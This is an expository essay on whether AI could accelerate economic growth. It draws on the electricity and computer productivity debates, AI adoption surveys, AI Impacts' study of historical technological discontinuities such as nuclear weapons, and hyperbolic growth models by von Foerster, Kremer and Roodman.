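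David described three common explanations. Official statistics might miss the benefits, enthusiasts might have oversold computers, or the economy might need decades to reorganise around them. He favoured the third, and argued that an observer in 1900 could have made Solow's complaint about electricity. His comparison dates computers from the memory chip and microprocessor of 1969–70, which puts 1990 at the same stage as 1900 for electricity. Dating them from the first electronic computers of the 1940s would make the delay look twice as long.

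A simpler explanation, which David attributes to the economist Daniel Sichel, is that computers earned too small a share of national income to add much to growth. An input's contribution to growth is roughly its own growth rate multiplied by its share of national income. Between 1987 and 1993, the amount of computer hardware in use grew by about 17% a year and software by about 15%. But hardware earned only about 0.9% of national income and software 0.7%, so together they added about a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth. Although David replied that this doesn't explain why the rest of productivity growth collapsed, it does explain how a technology can improve extremely fast with little effect on total growth. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody's productivity has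 risen that much.

Output per hour eventually began to grow faster around 1995, according to later data revisions, and the speed-up lasted roughly a decade. In 1996 Alan Greenspan, who chaired the US Federal Reserve, called the spread of computers and modern telecommunications a "once-in-a-century" event. Jones reports that productivity in private business grew by 1.1% a year from 1990 to 2003 and by 0.6% a year from 2003 to 2022. According to ITIF's *Will AI be the next growth engine* (2025), output per hour grew by 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and has grown by 1.6% a year since.

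David and Wright warned in 1999 against using electricity to predict the path of computers. The history of electricity was a good reason in 1990 not to give up on computers, but it would have been a poor guide to how large their gains would be or how long they would last.

### Two explanations for steady growth

Perhaps general-purpose technologies do not produce steps in growth, because their benefits arrive over decades, in one industry after another, and mostly raise the level of output. An invention that made everyone 20% richer over fifty years would add less than 0.4 percentage points to annual growth during that time and nothing afterwards. That would be hard to see among ordinary booms and recessions. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) cite the light bulb as an invention whose effect on growth faded once most people had it. But they expect general-purpose technologies to have longer-lasting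 effects, because these lead to many further inventions.

Alternatively, growth might have slowed without electricity and computers. Jones suggests that a new general-purpose technology every few decades may have kept the 2% trend going. If so, AI might do the same, and *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) includes that among the possible outcomes.

There is decent evidence that steady growth did not come for free. By the 2010s, doubling the density of computer chips took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the 1970s. Jones also divided the 2% growth since the 1950s into its sources:

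| Source of growth in US output per person | Percentage points per year |
|---|---|
| More research relative to the size of the economy | 0.7 |
| More education and skills | 0.5 |
| Better use of people's talents | 0.3 |
| A larger population, and so more people to find ideas | 0.3 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |

In Jones's theory, only the contribution from population can continue indefinitely, and population growth is slowing. But these figures measure people's efforts rather than the effect of particular inventions. Rising effort might have kept growth at 2% through thousands of small improvements, even without any great inventions.

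The idea that new inventions offset an underlying slowdown in growth is hard to test, because nobody can observe how fast the economy would have grown without electricity. It also requires an explanation of why successive inventions offset the slowdown almost exactly, instead of leaving growth at 1% in one era and 4% in the next. Growth was slow before 1995 and after the mid-2000s, as one would expect in gaps between technologies, but the slow growth could have had other causes.

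The second reading leaves more room for a step-change from AI than the first, although people usually offer it as a reason to expect little. If growth without electricity would have been 1%, then electricity added a percentage point that is not visible in the steady 2% trend. A technology with three times the effect would raise growth from the same 1% to 4%.

### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), is the best-known case for treating electricity as the guide to AI. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't imply small effects. They offer "normal technology" as a description of AI today, a forecast for the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it, and they reject the view of AI as something like a separate species.

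Their forecast depends on separating four stages that people often treat as one. In Narayanan's version, researchers first invent a method, such as the language model. Companies then turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Individuals start to use the products, and finally people and organisations change how they work. The first stage can move very fast without speeding up the last, which depends on training, regulation and management. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor expect use to lag decades behind what AI can do.

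*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that gradual early effects do not show that AI is like earlier technologies. The logic is sound, since something unprecedented could also start slowly. A more specific reply is that AI can do much of the work of its own adoption. Electric motors could not design factories, but in one scenario from Jones's 2026 talk, AI agents act as remote workers. Such an agent could connect itself to a company's software, write new procedures and train the staff.

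David's causes of delay help test this reply. AI could relieve the shortage of experts who know how to redesign a workplace. Old equipment should also be less of an obstacle, since most companies rent AI and do not need a new building to use it. But AI cannot by itself settle who is liable for its mistakes, change a licensing law or persuade managers to give up control. David also noted that a company's records and procedures don't wear out as a factory does, so age alone won't force anyone to replace them. The reply is therefore strongest for work done entirely on computers, where the delay could be much shorter than forty years.

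### How far companies have got

Surveys show AI is spreading quickly, though the totals depend on what counts as use. The first three rows below come from *The Agentic Economy* (2026). The last comes from *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), which scored how thoroughly large American companies had built AI into their work.

| Measure | Earlier | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EU firms using AI | 7.7% (2021) | 20.0% |
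| Firms using AI in OECD countries with data | 8.7% (2023) | 20.2% |
| Organisations regularly using AI in at least one function (McKinsey survey) | 78% (previous survey) | 88% |
| Large US non-technology firms with AI deeply integrated | 1% (2022) | 5.7% |

Including technology companies, 21% of the S&P 500 had deeply integrated AI or used it to produce goods or deliver services. Firms at an early stage of adoption were 1% to 3% less profitable than those without AI, while firms that had embedded it deeply were about 6% more profitable. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if firms had to go through a costly reorganisation before benefiting from AI, although well-run companies may also be better at adopting it.

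Other evidence suggests that AI is widely used but has changed work little. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) studied business accounts for ChatGPT up to March 2026. It found that use grew rapidly, through both new customers and heavier use by existing ones, but concluded that firms were still learning how to fit AI into their work. The software company ActivTrak tracked about 120,000 workers and classified only 2% as being at the stage where AI transforms how work is done, according to a July 2026 report cited in *Adoption Telemetry* (2026).

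Electric motors took twenty years to go from under 5% of factory power to just over half. The number of firms that use AI at all is not a fair comparison, because a factory with one electric motor would also have counted as a user. On measures of deeper use, AI in 2025 was about where electricity was in 1899. It was probably spreading faster, since deep use outside the technology sector grew almost sixfold in three years. Most of these figures predate the AI agents released later in 2026, which are the systems that the argument about self-adoption is about.

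### Choosing which inventions to count

Lists of past transitions usually include farming and the Industrial Revolution but leave out electricity and computers. These lists are compiled by finding times when growth appears to have sped up and then looking for the cause. AI forecasters start with an important invention and want to know how often such inventions lead to faster growth, which they can't learn from a list made only of accelerations.

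David and Wright quote a much longer list by the economists Richard Lipsey, Clifford Bekar and Kenneth Carlaw. It includes electricity, the internal combustion engine, motor vehicles, mass production, lasers and the internet, none of which produced a lasting rise in the US growth rate. If we add these six to farming and the Industrial Revolution, at most two of the eight raised the growth rate, instead of two out of two. The number may be only one, because there are doubts about whether farming did.

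The count of eight is also disputable. David and Wright worry that history has not been long enough for so many separate revolutions, and they treat several of the others as branches of electrification. One could go further and call everything since 1870 a continuation of the Industrial Revolution, which would bring the record back to two out of two. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, describes the same conflict in terms of time periods, noting that growth per person in the leading economies has been constant for 150 years, while growth in world product has accelerated over 10,000 years.

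Grouping the later inventions together is reasonable for describing history. Using that grouping to forecast AI's effects requires a reason to think AI will start a new era rather than become one more invention within the present one. A large effect on daily life is not enough, because electricity had one too. A fairer sample would pick technologies before looking at what happened to growth, although historians partly judge which inventions were great by their results.

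## Sudden jumps in single technologies

Important changes can fail to show up in national growth figures. The atomic bomb transformed warfare in 1945 without any visible effect on long-run economic growth, and a much more capable AI system could also appear well before economic output responded. Researchers at AI Impacts therefore looked for abrupt progress in single technologies to learn how likely it might be in AI. If AI advances in a jump, whoever makes the advance could gain a large lead, and earlier trends would give little warning.

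### Turning a jump into years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) calls an abrupt jump a discontinuity and measures it in years of progress at the earlier rate. In one simple example, a measure that had been rising by 2 units a year stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention now takes it to 800. Those 200 units would normally have taken 100 years, but only five have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For exponential trends, AI Impacts compares percentages instead. If something has been growing by 1% a year, a sudden quadrupling equals about 139 years of progress.

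The researchers collected around ninety suggestions of abrupt progress by asking on Facebook and Quora, searching Google Images for graphs with sharp turns, and offering rewards. According to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, the rewards ranged from $50 to $500. The researchers looked for measures with usable data for each technology they pursued, and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas. Around fifty suggestions remain unexamined or unfinished.

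| Type of discontinuity | Trends with at least one (of 38) | Total found |
|---|---|---|
| More than ten years | 20 | 88 |
| More than a century | 15 | 39 |
| More than ten years, and robust | 16 | 20 |
| More than a century, and robust | 12 | 14 |

"Robust" means a researcher judged the new value to be a clear break from a well-established trend. Many of the other discontinuities appear in sparse or erratic data, where any value could easily be far from the best guess.

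Ten events caused the fourteen discontinuities in the last row, since one event can affect several measures. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) describes each event.

| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
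| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of crossing with a weapon | about 500 |
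| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 |

### Carrying a weapon across the Atlantic

The size of a discontinuity depends heavily on which earlier trend the researchers extend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* covers the fastest vehicles that could have carried a weapon across the Atlantic, whether or not they did.

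| Year | Vehicle | Speed (knots) | Discontinuity (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1493 | Ships of Columbus's second voyage | 5.8 | 1,465 |
| 1884 | Steamship *Oregon* | 18.6 | 10 |
| 1919 | Converted bomber | 106 | 351 |
| 1938 | Focke-Wulf Condor | 174 | 19 |
| 1945 | Lockheed Constellation | 288 | 25 |
| 1957 | R-7 missile | about 10,000 | about 500 |

The 1493 figure is the least trustworthy. AI Impacts examined only 1492–93 and 1841–1957 because the records in between are too patchy, so very little data supports a trend before Columbus's second voyage. The 1493 jump isn't among the ten robust events.

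By 1909 the fastest ocean liners averaged about 26 knots, 7.4 knots more than the *Oregon* in 1884, a gain of about 0.3 knots a year. The bomber was 80 knots faster than the liners. At that pace, liners would have needed about 270 years to gain 80 knots, so the bomber, which came ten years later, was about 260 years early. But the liners' gain also equals growth of about 1.3% a year. If that is the trend, the bomber was only 95 years early and just misses the cut-off for a large discontinuity. AI Impacts used a fuller set of records and calculated 351 years.

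The choice matters even more for the 1957 missile. The next table uses only the speeds listed above.

| Years used for the earlier trend | Same number of knots added each year | Same percentage added each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1919–1945 | 1,375 years | 80 years |
| 1938–1945 | 584 years | 37 years |

AI Impacts' estimate of about 500 years is close to the one given by a straight line from 1938. The missile clearly broke from all of these trends, but the size of the jump could be 37 or 1,375 years depending on the trend used, so it is of little use for forecasting how large jumps can get.

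The bomber and the missile both beat the transatlantic speed record by such a large margin because neither could set a record until it could cross the ocean. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane could already fly at about 30 miles an hour, as fast as the liners of 1909, but early planes flew only hundreds of feet. Planes got faster for sixteen years without affecting the record. When one could finally fly the roughly 1,600 miles, the record reflected all those years of improvement at once. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must be going at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the ocean at all. Grace notes that someone following rocket speeds could have predicted this jump.

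### Nuclear weapons

Explosives improved very slowly for about a thousand years. The energy they released per kilogram rose from about 0.5 to 2 times that of TNT, and early nuclear weapons then raised it to around 4,500 times. Grace (2015), in *The Biggest Technological Leaps*, counts fewer than two doublings in 1,100 years, followed by more than eleven at once. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate, and at more than 3,000 years under the other trends the researchers tried, so the choice of trend matters much less here than it does for the missile.

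A nuclear bomb works by a chain reaction. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons, and each of these may split another nucleus or escape. Let *k* be the average number of further splits that each split causes. In a larger lump of uranium, a smaller share of the neutrons reaches the surface and escapes, so *k* is higher. The critical mass is the amount of uranium needed for *k* to reach 1.

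If each split uranium atom causes an average of 0.99 more to split (a *k* of 0.99), one split leads to about a hundred in total before the reaction dies out. At a *k* of 2, the number of splits doubles roughly every hundred-millionth of a second. After eighty doublings, which take less than a millionth of a second, about half a kilogram of uranium has split and released as much energy as about 8,000 tons of TNT.

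This is a threshold in the strict sense, because a little more material turns almost no effect into an enormous one, and the laws of physics determine where that happens. Most of the ten events involved no such threshold. Nothing special happens to a ship at the size of the *Great Eastern* or to a building at the height of Djoser's pyramid. The range planes needed to cross the Atlantic non-stop was a threshold only for that crossing. Louis Blériot had flown across the English Channel ten years earlier, in 1909.

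The jump in explosive energy was so large because of the fuel, not the chain reaction. Splitting a kilogram of uranium releases about 17 million times as much energy as exploding a kilogram of TNT, so even a very wasteful bomb would far outdo a chemical one. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) argues that both the energy density of the fuel and the chain reaction were necessary. Jet-powered cars could also go much faster than cars with ordinary engines, but the first jet cars to take the record beat it only narrowly and then kept improving. Nuclear weapons could not start out weak and improve in the same way, because below the critical mass there is no explosion.

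A reader objected to Grace that very weak nuclear weapons exist, such as the American Davy Crockett, which had a yield of about 10 tons of TNT. Another replied that the relevant measure is energy per kilogram. The Davy Crockett's warhead weighed around 25 kilograms, so it was still hundreds of times more powerful than the same weight of TNT. It also came more than a decade after the first bombs, when designers had learned to make small ones. Still, it shows that weak bombs were physically possible, so wartime needs and the scarcity of uranium and plutonium may partly explain why there were no early ones.

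### What the bomb changed more slowly

Military planners also care about cost, and by that measure the first nuclear weapons were no improvement. AI Impacts' estimates are in 2014 dollars.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Nuclear bomb, 1946, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Nuclear bomb, 1946, including development | $111,000 |

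The comparison is rough because the conventional figures cover only the explosive, while the nuclear ones cover the whole bomb. Nuclear explosives later became much cheaper. Weapons that the United States planned in 2013 would cost very roughly $400 per ton.

Energy per dollar is only a stand-in for what a country at war wants. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, suggests destruction per dollar and the chance of winning as better measures, but does not try to calculate them. In March 1945, nearly 300 American bombers carrying conventional firebombs killed around 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed a similar number. Japan was already close to defeat by then, and historians still disagree about how much the atomic bombs hastened its surrender. Measured by destruction and the outcome of that war, the change was much less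 abrupt than a factor of thousands suggests.

Grace guesses that progress is generally smoother on measures people care about more, but notes that nuclear weapons may be an exception. One plane could now do the work of hundreds, and planes and crews cost far more than the explosives they carried, so the total cost of destroying a city may have fallen more suddenly than the cost of explosive energy did. The bomb also mattered more for later wars than for the Second World War, since a country with many such weapons could destroy an enemy's cities within hours.

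### Why jumps happened

Grace found no single cause behind the ten events. Nuclear weapons and the 1987 superconductor followed discoveries in basic physics. The telegraph replaced ships with a different way to send a message, though it transmitted words so slowly that a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship. Other jumps seem to have happened because somebody wanted an extreme result and would accept its drawbacks. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high, when the previous record was about one mile. It was inaccurate and its shells carried little explosive, but Germany mainly wanted to frighten Parisians. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern* about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, and it ran at a loss for years.

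These last cases fit a wider pattern. Measures of one feature of a product, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. The three measures closest to overall value had none, but they were the hardest to measure, so the researchers could have missed some.

AI Impacts offers a theoretical reason to expect smoother progress in value for money. Suppose a gun becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel faster than 500 metres a second. Manufacturers will then spend up to nearly a hundred times more to reach that speed. The first gun to reach it will be much better but also much more expensive, so value for money will hardly jump.

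Grace doubts that this theory explains the first atomic bombs, although their cost seems to fit it. The theory requires people to know about an option and wait until it becomes affordable. Few physicists thought nuclear weapons were feasible before about 1939, and governments began to spend heavily on them soon afterwards. Grace suggests that the bombs could have been much cheaper, but that the United States paid extra to get them quickly. If so, a valuable technology can still appear abruptly when nobody expected it.

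Jumps also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the pace of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the change and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. It also has clear exceptions, such as the Egyptian pyramids, which reached 146.5 metres within about a century of Djoser's pyramid. Nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

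### How common jumps are

AI Impacts found a large, robust discontinuity in 12 of the 38 trends. This share can't be taken as the rate for technologies in general, because the researchers deliberately looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps. If 20 of 1,000 technologies had jumped, and people nominated 15 of these along with 25 others that only seemed to have jumped, nearly 40% of the nominated technologies would have jumped, although the true rate would be 2%. AI Impacts acknowledges this in its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* and treats its result as a loose upper bound.

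In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid favoring technologies known for sudden jumps by taking 50 from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors presumably did not choose articles on that basis. He judged, mostly from the articles, that 19 technologies had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the possible jumps big. He guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' test for large and robust discontinuities, and so estimated that about 10% of technologies have such a jump at some point.

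Sempere's sample is better, but the judgements are much looser. AI Impacts had examined eight of the technologies in it and found large, robust discontinuities in three. That share is close to his guess of a third, but eight cases are far too few to confirm it.

Another difficulty is that Sempere counted jumps at any point in a technology's history. A commenter on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, an online debate about AI, pointed out that forecasters usually want the chance of a jump at one particular time, such as when AI reaches human level. Sempere estimated that a technology which jumps at all has about a 1% chance of doing so in a given year. Combined with the 10% figure, this implies about a 1% chance per decade for a typical technology. For AI, he raised the chance of any jump to 30% and the yearly chance to 2%, which implies 5% to 6% per decade. He said he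 had no principled method for this adjustment and that the figures might apply only while humans do the research.

### Disputes over measures and time periods

In AI Impacts' data on ship size, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the past trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if civilian ships were on the same hyperbolic curve as warships. That curve, however, predicted infinitely large ships by the late 1860s, and by many measures nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for forty years. A hyperbola that fits past data can make a jump look expected and still predict later growth badly.

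The choice of period can have the same effect. When the researchers fitted a single straight line to all land speed records, no car was more than ten years ahead of the trend. When they split the records into several lines, they found four discontinuities of 12 to 25 years. Neither count includes the more important change in the rate of progress, which rose from 1.8 to 164 miles an hour per year around the time jet-powered cars arrived.

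Some critics think this flexibility makes the exercise useless. One commenter on Sempere's essay argued that, with enough hindsight and enough measures to choose from, researchers can make anything look continuous, including the Industrial Revolution. The commenter suggested asking whether a change was sudden for the people it affected, as European ships were for the Aztecs even though their builders had improved them gradually. Sempere replied that he had not tried to smooth jumps away. He counted wartime radar as a discontinuity even though engineers improved it through several versions. He added that if he had explained away some real jumps, his 24% rate of big ones would be too low.

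The reply defends Sempere's count but does not fully answer the criticism, because a gradual trend that only specialists follow can still surprise everyone else. A measure is most useful for forecasting if people could have chosen it beforehand and if it tracks something they care about. Energy per kilogram meets both conditions fairly well, since bombers can carry only a limited weight. The transistor is a harder case. Sempere listed the type now used in computer chips as a possible big jump, but critics in the online debate noted that it was at first slower and less reliable than its rival. They also cited data showing that computations per dollar improved at about the same rate before and after its invention.

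Measuring jumps in years also makes large jumps look small in fast-moving fields. A fourfold jump equals 139 years of progress if a technology improves by 1% a year, but only two years if it doubles annually. A commenter on Sempere's essay calculated that a secret AI project with 10,000 times the usual budget would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend in computing power at the time. AI Impacts would not have counted it as a discontinuity. A study that finds no ten-year jumps in AI could therefore miss changes large enough to give one developer a decisive advantage.

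### What AI Impacts concluded about AI

AI Impacts found the arguments for a large jump near human-level AI unconvincing, but it calls the question open. Its low starting estimate of the chance of such a jump relied partly on a count of about five verified discontinuities, each equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The wider study found 20 robust ones, and Grace wrote in 2020 that jumps seemed more common than she had thought, though still not very common. This somewhat weakens the case for a low starting estimate.

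The researchers also set aside jumps from zero. The first roller coaster was an infinite improvement in roller coasters, but it made little difference to the broader history of entertainment. They expect any important new ability in AI to show up on some older, broader measure, such as how well people can turn resources into profit. This seems right for most products, but it is less reassuring for abilities that nobody has needed to measure because no machine has had them.

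Of the ten events, nuclear weapons are the best precedent for a threshold in AI. Nuclear material produced no explosion below the critical mass, and above it released far more energy than any conventional explosive. AI systems have not followed the first half of that pattern, because they have been useful well short of human ability. A threshold could still exist for a narrower ability, such as running a research project without human help, where a system that fails at one essential step may be worth little until it succeeds at all of them.

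## Human history fitted by one accelerating curve

Some researchers think growth has sped up throughout history along a single hyperbolic curve, and that farming and industry were small deviations from it rather than sudden steps between slow stretches. Their forecasts are easy to check because such a curve reaches infinity on a definite date. The best-known forecast put that date at 13 November 2026.

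### A date for infinite population

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. All three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. Their formula is

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)⁰·⁹⁹

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. As *t* approaches 2026.87, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and *N* goes to infinity. The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday and fell on a Friday, and the researchers gave a margin of about five and a half years either way. But the fit was good, with a typical error of 7%.

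Because the exponent is close to 1, population in the formula doubles whenever the remaining time halves. It reaches about 1 billion in 1848, 2 billion in 1937, 4 billion in 1982 and 8 billion in 2004.

Von Foerster and colleagues chose this kind of curve because people can talk to each other and cooperate, so a larger population might cope better with its environment and grow faster. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because animals compete for food. The researchers did not say how cooperation would produce more food, but they pointed out that technology had kept up with population for two thousand years.

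They also calculated how well earlier rulers could have predicted the date from the population figures of their own time. Charlemagne's prediction would have been within 300 years, Elizabeth I's within 110 and Napoleon's within 30. The researchers were confident partly because they had to extend the curve only 4% beyond their data. This is misleading because, on a hyperbola, that last 4% contains infinitely many doublings of population, whereas the two thousand years of data covered about four.

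The table compares the formula with actual population. In a given year, the formula requires growth of 0.99 divided by the number of years left.

| Year | Population in the formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Yearly growth the formula requires | Actual yearly growth over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.1% | 1.8% |
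| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | 14% | about 0.9% so far |

The world's population stayed above the formula's prediction for more than thirty years after 1960, but its growth rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and then fell by half, as Roodman notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). From the early 1970s the formula predicted faster growth than actually occurred, and by 2020 it implied that the population would double every five years, which would take more births than women could physically have. Checking only the total would have made the forecast look successful until the mid-1990s, a quarter of a century after the trend behind it had ended.

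### More people, more ideas

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), by the economist Michael Kremer, supplied the mechanism that the engineers had left out. It combines a Malthusian economy with the idea that more people make more inventions. The simplest version has four steps.

With a fixed amount of land, output is *Y* = *Ap*^α, where *A* is technology and *p* is population. Income per person is then *y* = *Ap*^(α−1). Kremer puts α at about two thirds, so doubling the population without improving technology would cut income per person by about a fifth.

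Population grows when income is above subsistence and shrinks when it is below. In the long run, income therefore returns to subsistence, and technology determines population size. With α at two thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

A person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on how many other people there are, and an idea takes the same effort to invent whether ten people use it or ten million. So the growth rate of technology is proportional to population and equals *gp*, where *p* is population and *g* is the average person's inventiveness.

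Together, these give a population growth rate of *gp*/(1 − α). Doubling the population therefore doubles its growth rate, as it does in von Foerster's formula when the exponent is exactly 1.

To test this, Kremer compared population with its growth rate over a million years. On the best-fitting line, yearly growth rises by about 0.52 percentage points for every additional billion people and is almost zero when population is close to zero, as the theory requires. The table applies that line to some of his figures.

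| Period | Population at start | Yearly growth on Kremer's line | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–200 | 170 million | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| 1500–1600 | 425 million | 0.22% | 0.25% |
| 1800–1850 | 900 million | 0.47% | 0.58% |
| 1900–1920 | 1.6 billion | 0.85% | 0.83% |
| 1960–1970 | 3.0 billion | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1980–1990 | 4.5 billion | 2.3% | 1.8% |

This is a good fit for such a simple theory, but it doesn't show that population caused the acceleration. Literacy, trade and the stock of knowledge also rose over this period, so any of them would correlate with faster growth.

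Kremer has two answers. First, he argues that if technological growth depended only on existing knowledge and not on population, each doubling of technology would have to multiply its growth rate by about eight to match the historical record. Nothing like that happened in the twentieth century. Second, he compares societies that had no contact with each other, such as those of the Americas and Australia before Europeans arrived, and finds that those that started with more people had faster growth in technology and population. This is better evidence because it doesn't rely on a single world history in which everything rises together. But there were only a few such societies, and they also differed in the plants and animals available to them.

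The theory still predicts accelerating growth if, as one objection holds, inventions get harder to make. If each new idea improves technology by a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, doubling the population raises its growth rate by about 59% instead of 100%.

### Why more food stopped meaning more people

Kremer's theory also explains why population growth slowed. People need time to have and raise children, but the simple version of the theory assumes that population adjusts at once to whatever technology can support. When technology improved very slowly, population kept pace and income stayed near subsistence. As technology improved faster, population began to lag behind and income rose.

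Once incomes are high enough, families have fewer children. Kremer lists several possible reasons, including that parents' time becomes more valuable and that education does too, as in Galor's theory. Worldwide, the average number of births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to figures Roodman cites in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020).

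The loop broke at the link between food and people. People became richer and chose smaller families, whereas Von Foerster and colleagues had joked that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. Kremer wrote a quarter of a century after growth had peaked, so he was explaining the slowdown, not forecasting it. But his explanation fits what happened much better than a shortage of food or land does.

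If the explanation is right, growth accelerated in the past because better technology led to many more inventors, an effect that has now mostly stopped. Growth could still speed up if something else did the inventors' work, and some economists think AI might.

### Adding chance to the curve

David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, applied the same idea to world product, which kept growing quickly after population slowed down. He also allowed for luck. A plague or a lost invention can delay everything that comes after it, so history could have followed many paths under the same rule. His equation is

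d*Y* = (*sY*^(1+*B*) + *δY*) d*t* + *σ*√(*Y* · *Y*^(1+*B*)) d*W*

Here *Y* is world product, *s* measures how much growth comes from reinvesting output, *δ* is a constant rate of gain or loss, such as wear and tear, and *σ* sets the size of the random shocks, d*W*. Dividing by *Y* gives a growth rate of *sY*^*B* + *δ*, apart from the shocks. The growth pattern depends mainly on *B*. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential. If it is 1, the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, as in Kremer's simple theory of population.

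Roodman estimates *B* at 0.55 (standard error 0.05) using data from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Ignoring *δ* and the shocks, an economy ten times larger would grow about three and a half times as fast, and each doubling would take about a third less time than the one before. When he starts the equation from world product in 2019, half of the simulated paths reach infinity by 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. In the model, the chance that a path never reaches infinity is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. That figure is no guide to the real chance, because it assumes the equation is correct, which Roodman does not believe.

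The early data are also less informative than they look. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman multiplies an estimated 4 million people by a subsistence income of $400 a year, so the figure for world product adds no information beyond the population estimate, whose reliability researchers dispute. He therefore repeated the exercise with different data.

| Data | Estimate of *B* | Median date of infinite output |
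|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 2019 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Same, with lower early figures | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Same, with higher early figures | 0.62 | 2043 |
| 1 million BCE to 2019 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| 1 million BCE to 2019, with yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| 10,000 BCE to 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| 10,000 BCE to 2000, using Brad DeLong's estimates | 0.52 | 2022 |

The date hardly moves when the ancient figures are changed, but it moves a lot when recent years are added. With data up to 2000 the median date is 2031, and 19 more years of data push it back 16 years, to 2047. We would expect a delay of almost one year for each year of added data if growth had stopped accelerating. The date from DeLong's estimates has already passed.

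The same problem appears in growth rates. Roodman also fits a simple curve, without shocks, to the data, and it reaches infinity in 2047. That curve requires growth of about 6.4% a year in 2019 and 8.5% in 2026. World product actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7% a year, and has grown more slowly since. The economy is already well below the curve, though the curve has not failed as completely as the population formula, since 2047 is still two decades away.

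### Output in 1820

Roodman's equation can be used to test whether the Industrial Revolution was a break from the earlier growth pattern or just a random fluctuation within it. He fitted the equation only to data up to 1700 and simulated many paths from there to 1820. Actual output in 1820, about $741 billion in 1990 prices, was higher than in 95% of them. When he added the 1820 figure and simulated paths to 1870, actual output was again unexpectedly high, and the same happened for 1913.

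All three dates came out above the 90th percentile. One such result would not be very strange, but in a series of fourteen tests, a run of three would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The results since 1990 have all been low. A single curve therefore does not capture either the nineteenth century, when growth was faster than earlier acceleration would suggest, or recent decades, when it has been slower and steadier.

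The equation fits living standards even worse. When Roodman fits it to world product per person, the typical simulated path reaches infinity before 6600 BCE. Income per person hardly rose for thousands of years and then rose rapidly, and no curve of this type can easily match both patterns. The good fit for total output comes largely from the period when output grew because population did.

Roodman still thinks economists should take the acceleration seriously, because standard theory explains it more easily than it explains steady growth. In the usual model, growth settles at a constant rate only because economists assume technology improves at a constant rate. If people can invest in technology as they do in machines, growth accelerates.

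Roodman gives an example with labour, capital, skills and technology, each starting at 1 unit and together producing 1 unit of output. One generation's investment adds 1 unit to each. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so it adds 4 units to each input, raising each from 2 to 6. Output then rises ninefold, to 36.

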